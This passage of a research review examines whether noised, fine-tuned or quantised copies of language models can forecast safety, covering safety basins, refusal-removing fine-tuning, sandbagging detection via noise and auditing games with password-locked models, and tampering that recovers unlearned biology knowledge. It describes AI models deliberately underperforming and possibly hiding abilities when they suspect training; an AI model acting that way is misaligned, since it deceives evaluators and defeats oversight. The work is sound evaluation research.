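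r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r).

For unlimited post-training siblings from one run, the figure is 0.811/√0.984. The table applies these formulas to the study's averages.

| Models tested | Error in recipe's average rate | Error in rate of one new retrained sibling | Correlation with its profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.4 points | 4.9 points | 0.81 |
| One run, unlimited post-training siblings | 2.7 points | 4.4 points | 0.82 |
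| Three runs, one model each | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | 0.87 |
| Unlimited runs | 0 points | 3.4 points | 0.90 |

The numbers are illustrative. The failure rate measured by the judge is nearly double the true rate, and the split between runs and post-training seeds depends on the judge. The 32-to-19 split that Chang and colleagues calculated after correcting for the judge's errors also gives 2.7 points for unlimited siblings, but using it here mixes two scales.

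Noised copies of one checkpoint all come from the same pretraining run, so they can at best stand in for post-training siblings (m). Even then, they would reduce the error in forecasting a retrained sibling's failure rate only from 4.9 to 4.4 points, and would barely change the forecast of its profile. They may well do worse, because they share the effects of a single post-training seed, while each post-training sibling has its own. The study included no noised copies, so how much of this small gain they could provide is unknown.

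Stand-ins have more room to improve predictions for a post-training sibling, at least for its failure rate. Predicting that rate from one tested model gives an error of about 3.0 points, and testing unlimited siblings would reduce it to 2.1. A stand-in could add very little to predictions of the failure profile, because the unaltered model's profile already correlates with its post-training sibling's at 0.984.

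### When the post-training changes

That near-perfect agreement depends on using the same post-training data. Chang and colleagues post-trained some of their base models again with safety examples from other public sources, keeping the number of examples and the number of refusals of harmful requests the same. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had profiles that correlated at only 0.558. When the pretraining runs also differed, the correlation was 0.470. Changing the safety examples affected which jailbreaks worked far more than repeating pretraining had. Real updates usually change the examples, so 0.558 may be a better guide to them than 0.984. That figure comes from one data recipe, though checks on two others gave 0.553 and 0.578.

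Further training on harmless data can also change the failure rate, by an amount that depends on chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, with five random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one dataset, the share fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Some of that spread comes from randomness in the model's answers, since a single model's score also varied when they repeated the test.

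The direction of change was much more consistent. Fine-tuning on either dataset made both open models less safe, so testing one fine-tuned copy would have correctly predicted the direction for the others and roughly the size of the change. That prediction would have been wrong for GPT-4o-mini. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before, probably because the company had built safeguards into the service. A developer's private training methods can evidently reverse a result that holds for open models.

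Two models can also pass the same tests and then respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a billion-weight model 49 billion tokens into pretraining. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text. One received ordinary web text, and another received safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They then fine-tuned all six identically to refuse harmful requests. After this fine-tuning, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful test requests and the safety copy refused 88.2%.

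The researchers next trained both copies on the same preference data to make their answers more helpful. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The web copy's refusal rate also fell more after reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, by 16.9 points compared with 6.1 for the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. The order of the training text also mattered. In the preference training, the refusal rate fell by about 21 points when a model had seen a batch of web text before the safety text, and by about 36 when it had seen the same two batches in the opposite order.

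Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model family, Pythia, where the losses were 25.3 and 10.5 points. In the main experiment, however, their safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The safety copy's advantage shrank as the final batch became smaller relative to the earlier training, from 9.1 points at about 1% to 3.0 points at 0.1% (less than the variation between seeds) and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. For a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, and they did not test a final batch of that size.

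Matching test scores are a weak reason to choose a particular stand-in when a developer wants to predict how the next round of post-training will change a model's refusals. A copy of the checkpoint the developer is about to train has exactly the same training history, including the last stretch of pretraining, while another model with the same scores may not.

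## Does tolerance of weight noise predict safety after further training?

Noised copies might still be useful even if they fail on different prompts from a future model. If a checkpoint keeps refusing harmful requests when random noise disturbs its weights, it may also keep refusing after someone fine-tunes or compresses it. Testers could then use noise to judge how easily a model's safety breaks, as well as to reveal abilities it hides. So far, the evidence supports such forecasts only for small changes with no particular aim, and even those forecasts are rough. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in a particular direction, which random noise almost never tests.

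### The safety basin

The idea comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, who measured how far they could move a model's weights before it stopped refusing. They drew a random direction d and rescaled it so that its length in each layer i matched the length of the model's own weights there:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖.

They then tested copies with weights θ + αd̂ for a range of α values. With α = 0.1, each layer moves by a tenth of its own length. They recorded each copy's harmful compliance, S(α), which is the percentage of 80 harmful requests that it failed to refuse.

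In four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, harmful compliance stayed low when the weights were changed slightly, then jumped abruptly as the changes grew. Peng and colleagues call the low region the safety basin. A model outside it could still be capable. At α = −0.25, where α gives the size and direction of the change, a copy of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-chat solved an arithmetic problem correctly but also began explaining how to create computer viruses. At α = 0.25, the copy still refused. At −0.5 and 0.5 it wrote nonsense, which the team's main check would count as compliance because it looks only for refusal phrases. Scoring with a second judge, LLaMAGuard 2, also produced a basin-shaped curve.

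The team summarised each basin in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], for S(α) < S_max.

Here S_max is 100, α is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5, and E is the average, which they took over three random directions. If the noised copies comply with 15% of harmful requests on average, the score is 85.

As written, the formula leaves out copies that comply with every request, so it measures the depth of the basin and largely ignores its width. Suppose model A complies with 10% of requests up to α = 0.1 and with all of them beyond that, while model B stays at 10% up to α = 0.4 and then also complies with all of them. Both score 90, although B tolerates four times as much noise. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately.

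The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. Removing that prompt cut the score of one version of Mistral-7B from 74.11 to 20.78. Noise can also make a model look safer than it is. Some slightly noised copies resisted jailbreaks that attackers had tailored to the original weights, although the LLaMA-2 test used only six such prompts.

### How well the score tracked fine-tuning

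To test whether the score predicts safety after further training, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on the same base, on small sets of harmful examples. The last four columns show how often the models complied with a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
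| Vicuna-7B | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score remained slightly safer, which the team presents as evidence that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. But the unaltered models' compliance rates, 0.2% and 2.5%, would have predicted the same order. The gaps after fine-tuning were also 1.3 to 4 points, smaller than the nine-point spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found in one of their settings.

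A more informative test would use two models that VISAGE and the plain compliance rate rank differently. Peng and colleagues had such a pair in LLaMA-3-8B-instruct and LLaMA-2. LLaMA-3 scored higher on VISAGE but complied with two of the 520 requests, while LLaMA-2 complied with one. The fine-tuning comparison did not include LLaMA-3.

The choice of training data affected safety far more than the difference in VISAGE score did. When the team mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, both models stayed about as safe as before. LLaMA-2 started both experiments with the same score, so the score could not have predicted whether the model would comply with 95% of harmful requests or almost none after training.

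In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used VISAGE to track how safety drifts when a developer keeps training a model on harmless data. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. They chose the examples either at random or by one of two methods based on the gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the model's weights.

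| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmful compliance | LLaMA-3.1-8B: VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, the score fell as harmful compliance rose. That makes VISAGE a reasonable measure of damage already done, but the team took each score after the training that caused the damage. The starting score failed to predict which model would end up safer here, since Qwen began with the higher score and ended up less safe than LLaMA under all three selections. The unaltered models' compliance rates would have led to the same wrong forecast.

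Comparing scores between models may be a mistake in any case, since Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model. In a longer experiment with four training rounds, the ranking reversed. Average harmful compliance under standard fine-tuning was 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for LLaMA, with large variation between rounds. Across these two studies, VISAGE's prediction was correct for one comparison, and whether it was correct for the other depends on how long training lasted. In both comparisons, VISAGE pointed to the same model as the plain compliance rate.

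### What noise can guarantee

A mathematical bound would be more useful than a correlation, because it would hold for fine-tuning data that nobody has seen yet. Chen and colleagues derive one by adapting randomized smoothing, a technique for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. They apply it to changes in the weights. Let p₀ be the average safety score, between 0 and 1, of noised copies of the original model. Let p₁ be the same average for noised copies of the fine-tuned model, and let D be the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights. Then

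p₁ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − D/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The bound works because the two sets of noised copies overlap. If fine-tuning moves the weights by much less than σ, a typical noised copy of the new model could almost as easily have come from the old one, so the two average safety scores can't differ much. With σ = 0.003 and p₀ = 0.9, the bound guarantees an average of at least 83% if the weights move by 0.001, 61% if they move by 0.003, and 2% if they move by 0.01.

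The guarantee needs no assumption about the fine-tuning data, so it covers deliberate attempts to remove a model's refusals. But it applies to the average noised copy of the fine-tuned model, and the model people use normally has no noise added. The fine-tuned model itself could be unsafe even if most of its noised copies are safe.

The guarantee also covers only very small distances. Chen and colleagues put its limit at about 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far various kinds of training move that model.

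| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| The same, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Back to its base model | 25.98 |
| To an official further-trained version | 152.06 |
| To the maths version | 1,820.83 |

Even the shortest move is seven times longer than the guarantee covers. To guarantee a score of 50% after the 3.14 move, a developer would need a model whose noised copies still gave safe answers 90% of the time with σ at about 2.4, or 800 times larger, and no such model exists.

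Chen and colleagues point out that all but the longest of these distances are less than the basin's radius of about 251, which is the total distance that noise of σ = 0.003 moves the model. They take this as support for the idea that fine-tuning inside the basin preserves a model's abilities. The comparison is misleading for safety, because the base model, which has had no refusal training, is only a tenth of the radius away. The training on harmful requests also moved the weights less than any other training did.

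### Why noise misses the harmful directions

Noise barely moves a model along any one direction chosen in advance, because a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it. Ignoring sign, the cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions (0 if they are perpendicular) averages approximately

√(2/(πn)).

In three dimensions the average is about 0.5. With 7 billion weights it is about 0.00001.

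A harmful fine-tuning run moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by 0.071. Noise of σ = 0.003 moves them by 251, more than 3,000 times as far, but typically by less than 0.003 in the direction of fine-tuning. A noised copy would need a draw about 24 standard deviations from the mean to move as far in that direction as fine-tuning did, which will never happen in practice. Raising σ to 0.071 would make the noise large enough, but the model's coding score had already dropped to zero at σ = 0.006.

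Peng and colleagues had the same problem plotting the path of a fine-tuning run. The path is nearly perpendicular to any random direction, so it would barely show up on a map of the basin drawn along random directions. They instead plotted it along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, and found that each pass through the harmful data moved the model further towards the basin's edge and finally past it.

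In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much narrower the basin is in harmful directions. They compared two directions for each of three models: the alignment direction, which runs from the base model to its safety-trained version, and the harmful direction, which comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table gives the largest step in each direction that left the model safe, measured on the team's relative scale.

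| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful directions must be a small minority of those perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues treat all perpendicular directions as potentially harmful because harmful fine-tuning was almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction (a cosine of about 0.0006). But their random directions were also nearly perpendicular to it (about 0.0085), and models tolerate random steps best. If perpendicular movement were dangerous in general, a little noise would make any model unsafe.

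Their training method, which penalises weight changes perpendicular to the alignment direction, does reduce unsafe answers. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a news-sorting task in which a tenth of the examples were harmful, the penalty cut unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy on the task. Penalising changes along the alignment direction instead left unsafe answers high. But the perpendicular penalty restricts nearly every direction in which the weights could move, so some of the benefit may come simply from keeping the model close to where it started.

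### Compressed models

Random noise seems to imitate compression better than it imitates further training, because nobody chooses the direction of compression's weight changes in order to change behaviour. The usual method, quantisation, stores numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing time. At 4 bits, each weight must take one of 16 levels, so every weight shifts slightly. The weights themselves determine these rounding errors, which need not act like random noise.

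In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared quantisation with two kinds of noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Weight noise makes a noised copy, while activation noise disturbs the model's activations as it runs. They measured ordinary ability by average accuracy on 11 tasks, and harmful compliance with two AI judges (HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3) and a check for refusal phrases.

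| Version of the model | Accuracy | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, level 0.10 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |

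Weight noise correctly predicted that quantisation would make the model less safe. As a forecast for the version with 4-bit weights, noise of σ = 1 also beat the unaltered model on all three measures. By HarmBench's count, for example, it missed by 6.3 points and the original by 10.3. (This σ is evidently on a different scale from Chen and colleagues' 0.003, since a literal 1 would swamp the weights.)

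But relative to the loss in general performance, the noise weakened safety less than quantisation did. The model with 4-bit weights was slightly more accurate than the σ = 1 copy, yet it complied with more harmful requests. A tester who chose σ to match the quantised model's general performance would therefore have underestimated the danger. A larger σ could have matched almost any compliance rate, but the tester would have had to know the quantised model's rate first to choose the right value.

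Activation noise came closer to matching the version with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. Accuracy was within a point, and two of the three compliance measures almost matched. This may be because the noise disturbed the same part of the computation as the rounding, but the match could be a coincidence, since the comparison covered only one model and a few noise levels.

A further experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a model's tolerance of 4-bit weights can improve without its tolerance of weight noise improving. They gave the model extra safety training, then a short final stage that adjusts the weights according to how randomly perturbed copies perform. The final stage reduced harmful compliance in the version with 4-bit weights from 9.0% to 6.7% by HarmBench's count, and from 13.7% to 8.3% when judged by refusal phrases. Under weight noise of σ = 2, all three measures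 stayed the same, so tracking only tolerance of weight noise would have missed the improvement.

The forecast is rarely necessary for quantisation, because a developer who has the weights can quantise them in the way users are likely to and test the result directly.

### Which further training noise can speak for

Chen and colleagues argue that the damage from random noise should be an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning aims to improve the model and noise does not. They tested this on small language models with 127 million weights, pretrained in different ways. They added noise to each model, separately fine-tuned it on new text, and measured its loss on the original training text. All the models started at a loss of about 3.1. The table shows three models at the largest noise level and the largest fine-tuning distance.

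| How the model was pretrained | Noise | Web text | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| With noise added to the weights | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |
| With mild noise in the activations | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |

The model trained with noisy weights tolerated noise best and forgot least, which fits the argument. But the model trained with noisy activations tolerated noise better than the standard model and still forgot more on all three kinds of text. Fine-tuning also did more damage than noise to every model in the table, although it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. The damage from noise was therefore not an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning that moves the weights equally far. The experiment measured loss on ordinary text, so it doesn't directly test safety.

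Chen and colleagues tested safety by moving Qwen2.5-7B along the directions of three real fine-tuning runs, stretching each to the same length as their random noise. The direction of the official further-trained version, whose training data they consider similar to the original's, gave a basin much like the one under random noise. The direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides. Along the direction of ten training steps on harmful requests, refusals collapsed quickly while general knowledge, maths and coding held up.

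They found a similar difference with code. Training on programs with hidden security flaws can cause emergent misalignment, and the safety basin was much narrower in the direction of that training than in the direction of training on secure programs. The basin for general knowledge was about equally wide in both directions.

Random noise is therefore most informative about models that a developer trains further on more of the same kind of data. It is less reliable for ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, and almost useless for fine-tuning meant to remove refusals. A model that stops refusing under slight noise deserves suspicion, but passing this test doesn't rule out that fine-tuning could easily remove its refusals. If a developer has even a rough idea of what users will train on, fine-tuning a copy on a sample of that data is a more direct test. It can also take little data and computing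 power. Peng and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples, five passes over them and four chips to make LLaMA-2 comply with 85% of harmful requests.

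## Using modified copies to reveal abilities the present model hides

Random noise predicts the effects of fine-tuning poorly, but revealing an ability the model already has is easier. The noise only has to disrupt whatever suppresses the ability while leaving the ability itself mostly working, which doesn't require imitating any training. The result describes the present checkpoint, but it also matters for later versions, because a small change in post-training might be enough to make the hidden ability appear.

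### Adding noise to catch sandbagging

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test for sandbagging that needs only the weights and a set of questions with known answers. The tester first records the unaltered model's accuracy, b. They then make noised copies, raising σ in steps from 0 to 0.01, and give each copy the same questions. Two copies made with the same σ can behave quite differently, so the tester runs five trials. The best accuracy in the sweep is m, and the improvement ratio is

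φ = m / b.

An ordinary model should only get worse as the noise grows, so its φ stays close to 1, but a sandbagging model may improve before it collapses. If a model scores 40% without noise and 60% with the best amount of noise, its φ is 1.5. The sweep includes noise levels well above those at which some models collapse, including the Qwen model that Chen and colleagues tested.

Even an honest model will usually have a φ slightly above 1, because m is the best of several scores and some will be high by chance. Suppose noise has no effect on a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and a tester scores it at ten noise levels, with a fresh 100 questions each time. The best of the ten scores will be about 58% on average, which gives a φ of about 1.15. Longer tests and repeated trials reduce this error, but without them a φ of 1.1 or 1.2 is little evidence of hidden ability.

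A high ratio is also weaker evidence of sandbagging when sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbags, and a test based on noise misses 4% of the sandbagging models and wrongly flags 4% of the others, only about one in five of the models it flags will be sandbagging.

### Why the suppression might break first

To give a wrong answer on purpose, a model has to work out the right answer and then avoid it. A reader's comment on the forum post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* suggests that deceiving is therefore more complex than answering truthfully, so anything that impairs complex behaviour will make a model more truthful. ("Fuzzing" here means adding noise to a model's weights or activations.)

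A small calculation shows what has to happen for this to work. Let a be the probability that a copy can still find the right answer, and s the probability that the suppression still works. Ignoring lucky guesses, the copy's accuracy is

a(1 − s).

As an invented example, suppose the unaltered model has ability a = 0.8 and suppression s = 0.5, so it scores 40%. If noise lowers a to 0.76 and s to 0.2, the copy scores 61%, and φ is about 1.5. If the noise instead halves both, the copy scores 30% and looks like an honest model getting worse. So the test works only when the suppression is more fragile than the ability.

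That won't always be true. In the research on safety basins, refusals sometimes broke down before other skills did and sometimes lasted as long. The same reader expects noise to become less useful as models improve and their deception becomes more deeply ingrained. The reader also thinks that on very difficult tasks, noise might destroy the ability long before it stops the deception.

### Later tests

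Researchers make models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because they have no confirmed case of a frontier model doing so for reasons of its own that they could use as a test. The simpler of two methods is to tell the model in the prompt to do badly. The other, called password-locking, trains the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a particular string, the password. Anyone who has the password can then check what the model can do.

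The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* announced a comparison of ten detection methods, including one that used noise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest behind it. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. The second team classified one model correctly at first, and two once the rules allowed fine-tuning.

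The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they knew the answers. They applied it through a small set of added weights instead of changing every weight. They had first checked that this version reproduced the original effect on models prompted to sandbag, where the ratio was typically about 2. In the password-locked models, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't.

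The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.018), but it is too small to identify a sandbagger. The ratios had standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen honest one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Taylor and Bloom add in an informal commentary, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging paper*, that the method needed a surprising amount of computing power.

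Taylor and colleagues also found that the ratio was higher the further a model had fallen below the original it was made from (a correlation of 0.74). Some of that correlation is probably arithmetic, since an unluckily low score before noise was added would raise both quantities. The trend was much the same with and without the password, so adding noise seems to detect any underperformance, deliberate or not. That is a serious weakness for catching sandbaggers, but it matters less for forecasting a later version, because better post-training could also fix unintentional underperformance.

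Results on more recent models are mixed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recovering knowledge from four models that were told to answer wrongly. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The fine-tuned copies were trained on a few correctly answered questions.

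| Model | Told to answer wrongly | With noise | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 74.5% |

Noise recovered about as much hidden ability as fine-tuning did for Qwen, but much less for Mistral and Llama, and it slightly lowered GPT-OSS's score. A tester who relied on noise alone would have concluded that GPT-OSS was already performing at full ability. The Llama result also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

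Some of Llama's improvement may not reflect knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, and a model that avoids right answers scores less, so noise that makes its answers random will raise its score. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, noise raised Llama from 14.5% to 24.7%, almost exactly the guessing rate, while the fine-tuned copy scored 57.9%. The rise from noise suggests that the model had been avoiding right answers, but it doesn't show how much the model knows.

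Adding noise was least effective at revealing hidden abilities when the model had been trained to hide them. On two password-locked versions of a Mistral model, Niyigaba and colleagues measured about 16% accuracy with noise, compared with 39% and 21% after fine-tuning. They also tested two "circuit-broken" versions, which had been trained further so that their internal activations differed when the password was missing. Noised copies of these versions scored 0.0% and 0.1%, while fine-tuned copies scored 55% and 34%.

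Fine-tuning recovered more than noise did in all four of these models, although it still fell well short on the password-locked ones. A method that only changed the prompt scored 57% and 50% on those. There had been some reason to expect noise to recover more, because it disturbs the whole model at once. Fine-tuning seems to alter only a narrow part of how a model works, so it might miss a suppression mechanism that training had spread more widely.

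Two smaller reports are also discouraging. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* calls noise "surprisingly ineffective" in one of its experiments, but credits Tice and colleagues with partly unlocking password-locked models. The research group EleutherAI looked for hidden misalignment instead of hidden ability, measuring how much noise changed models' predictions on a benchmark of models deliberately trained to misbehave. Noise in the activations separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Noise in the weights separated them poorly, and the misaligned models' predictions changed slightly less than the aligned models' did, the opposite of what the group had expected. EleutherAI was not planning further work on the method.

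Based on these results, a large improvement under noise is good evidence that a model can do better than it has shown. The test is worth running when a tester has no worked answers to train the model on. But a lack of improvement is almost no evidence that the model has shown its full ability, especially if it might have learned to sandbag during training.

### Training a copy on one worked answer

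In the auditing game, fine-tuning revealed far more hidden ability than noise did. The second team trained copies of a model on a single correct answer to a test question. The table uses the game's code names and gives accuracy before and after that training, and with the password where there was one.

| Model and task | Before | With password | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging), reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% |
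| Cedar (sandbagging), science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar (sandbagging), hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Oak (sandbagging), hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab (honest), science questions | 55% | none | 65% |
| Reference model (honest), reasoning | 61% | none | 71% |
| Maple (honest), noughts and crosses | 5% | none | 59% |

Every copy of a sandbagging model did at least as well as the password-unlocked model. Before the second team could train copies, it estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and called Cedar the only one of the five models fit to deploy. Afterwards, it raised its estimate to 96%. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises, and the figure in the table comes from later analysis.

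Honest models improved too. On the reasoning test, the trusted reference model gained 10 points and Cedar gained 17, so a gain of about 10 points does not prove sandbagging. Maple's score at noughts and crosses jumped because the computer opponent always replied in the same way, so a copy that had memorised one winning game could win again by repeating the moves. The copy's higher score reflects this memorisation and shows little about how well the original could play.

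Oak is harder to interpret. Training added 36 points, but the password added only 13, so the copy seems to exaggerate the hidden ability by a wide margin. However, the team had made Oak from Llama-3.3-70B, which scored about 56% on the same exercises, so Oak had probably lost some skill when it learned to sandbag. Llama itself scored 63% after the same one-answer training, close to Oak's 64%. So although the copy was misleading about how much Oak was holding back, it was a very good guide to what the underlying model could do with a little training, which is more useful for forecasting later versions.

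The choice of training task mattered more for Oak than for Cedar. Cedar sandbagged on almost everything, and training it on one task often restored its performance on others. Oak sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and training it on reasoning or programming questions did not raise its hacking score. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore their scores either. A tester who doesn't suspect a particular ability may therefore never make the copy that would reveal it.

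Taylor and Bloom doubt how far any of this applies to a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Their models had been trained to imitate a weaker model and probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging. A model with its own reasons might have to think through when and how to underperform, which could leave traces in its written reasoning. It might also resist training by performing well whenever it suspects it is being trained and sandbagging elsewhere.

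### Altered copies as cautious estimates

Developers sometimes try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. Testers can then check whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. They can measure this more precisely than other hidden abilities because they know what the model could do before unlearning.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 models from which developers or researchers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. All were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. The team applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one publicly released model. They then tried 11 ways of recovering the knowledge. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six altered the model itself. Of those six, two changed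 its activations and four changed its weights, either by fine-tuning or by removing some of them.

The next table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the best checkpoint from each of five unlearning methods, along with the average for all eight methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing scores about 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt | Best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
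| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Average of all eight methods | 28% | 32% | 61% |

Altering copies of the model recovered nearly all of the knowledge in most cases, whereas a tester using only prompts would have concluded that most of it was gone. The main exception was the model treated with tamper attack resistance, which had damaged it so badly that it often struggled to write fluently.

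Che and colleagues tested whether altered copies could show a developer what knowledge a model might reveal under prompts that nobody has invented yet. They used their five prompt methods as stand-ins for those unknown prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuned copy recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five methods. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private prompt method that most of the team had no access to, and the fine-tuned copies matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

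These copies give a cautious upper estimate, but they predict the actual figure poorly. On average across the eight methods, the best prompt scored 4.5 points above the unaltered model and 29 points below the best altered copy, so the unaltered model's score is a much closer forecast of the real result. However, that forecast is always too low, while the altered copy's is always too high. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may well prefer an estimate that is too high.

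Without making altered copies, a developer could have assumed that unlearning had removed nothing and used the original model's 70% as an upper estimate. That score was also higher than anything the prompts achieved. The altered copies improved on this estimate by about nine points on average, and by 34 for tamper attack resistance. They are more useful for detecting sandbagging, because there is usually no earlier, uninhibited version of the model to use instead.

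Fine-tuning to restore the knowledge gave the upper estimates, while milder changes, such as disturbing the activations, removing some weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text, were better at showing which models would be more vulnerable to prompts. When the team forecast the best prompt's success from the results of four other methods, the forecast correlated with its actual success at 0.77 if all four used prompts, and at 0.83 if some of them altered the model. The share of variation explained therefore rose from about 59% to 69%. This evidence is weaker than 65 independent models would provide, because most of the 65 models tested are successive checkpoints from the same eight training runs.

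The team also looked for patterns across all 11 methods. Their results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model, a column for each method, and the amount of knowledge recovered in each cell. If a single quantity, such as how deeply the knowledge was buried, explained all the results, the columns would rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds the smallest number of such quantities that reproduces the table well. Three of them explained 89% of the variation, so the 11 methods seem to exploit a few shared weaknesses. This is encouraging for stand-ins because a few well-chosen alterations might reveal most of what a larger set would.

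There are two reasons to be cautious about the 89%. First, it may reflect fine-tuning more than prompts, because the analysis gives more weight to methods whose results vary more between models, and the fine-tuned copies produced by far the largest recoveries. Second, the most important of the three components separated the two kinds of fine-tuning that restore knowledge from everything else. These two kinds apparently measure something different from vulnerability to prompts, which would explain why they work better as an upper limit than as a forecast.

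A smaller experiment on refusals gave similar results. Across nine models, three components explained 96% of the variation in how well attacks overcame refusals, and fine-tuning was usually the most effective attack. With only nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of prompts and the success of alterations.

### Testing versions trained for a dangerous task

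The forum post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, applies the same reasoning to company policy. Companies normally test the general-purpose model they plan to release. The post argues that they should also train and test versions made to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing biological weapons. Testing only the general-purpose model shows what it does when asked, but not how capable someone could make it at that task. When the post appeared, only OpenAI had committed to testing such specialized versions, and its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so.

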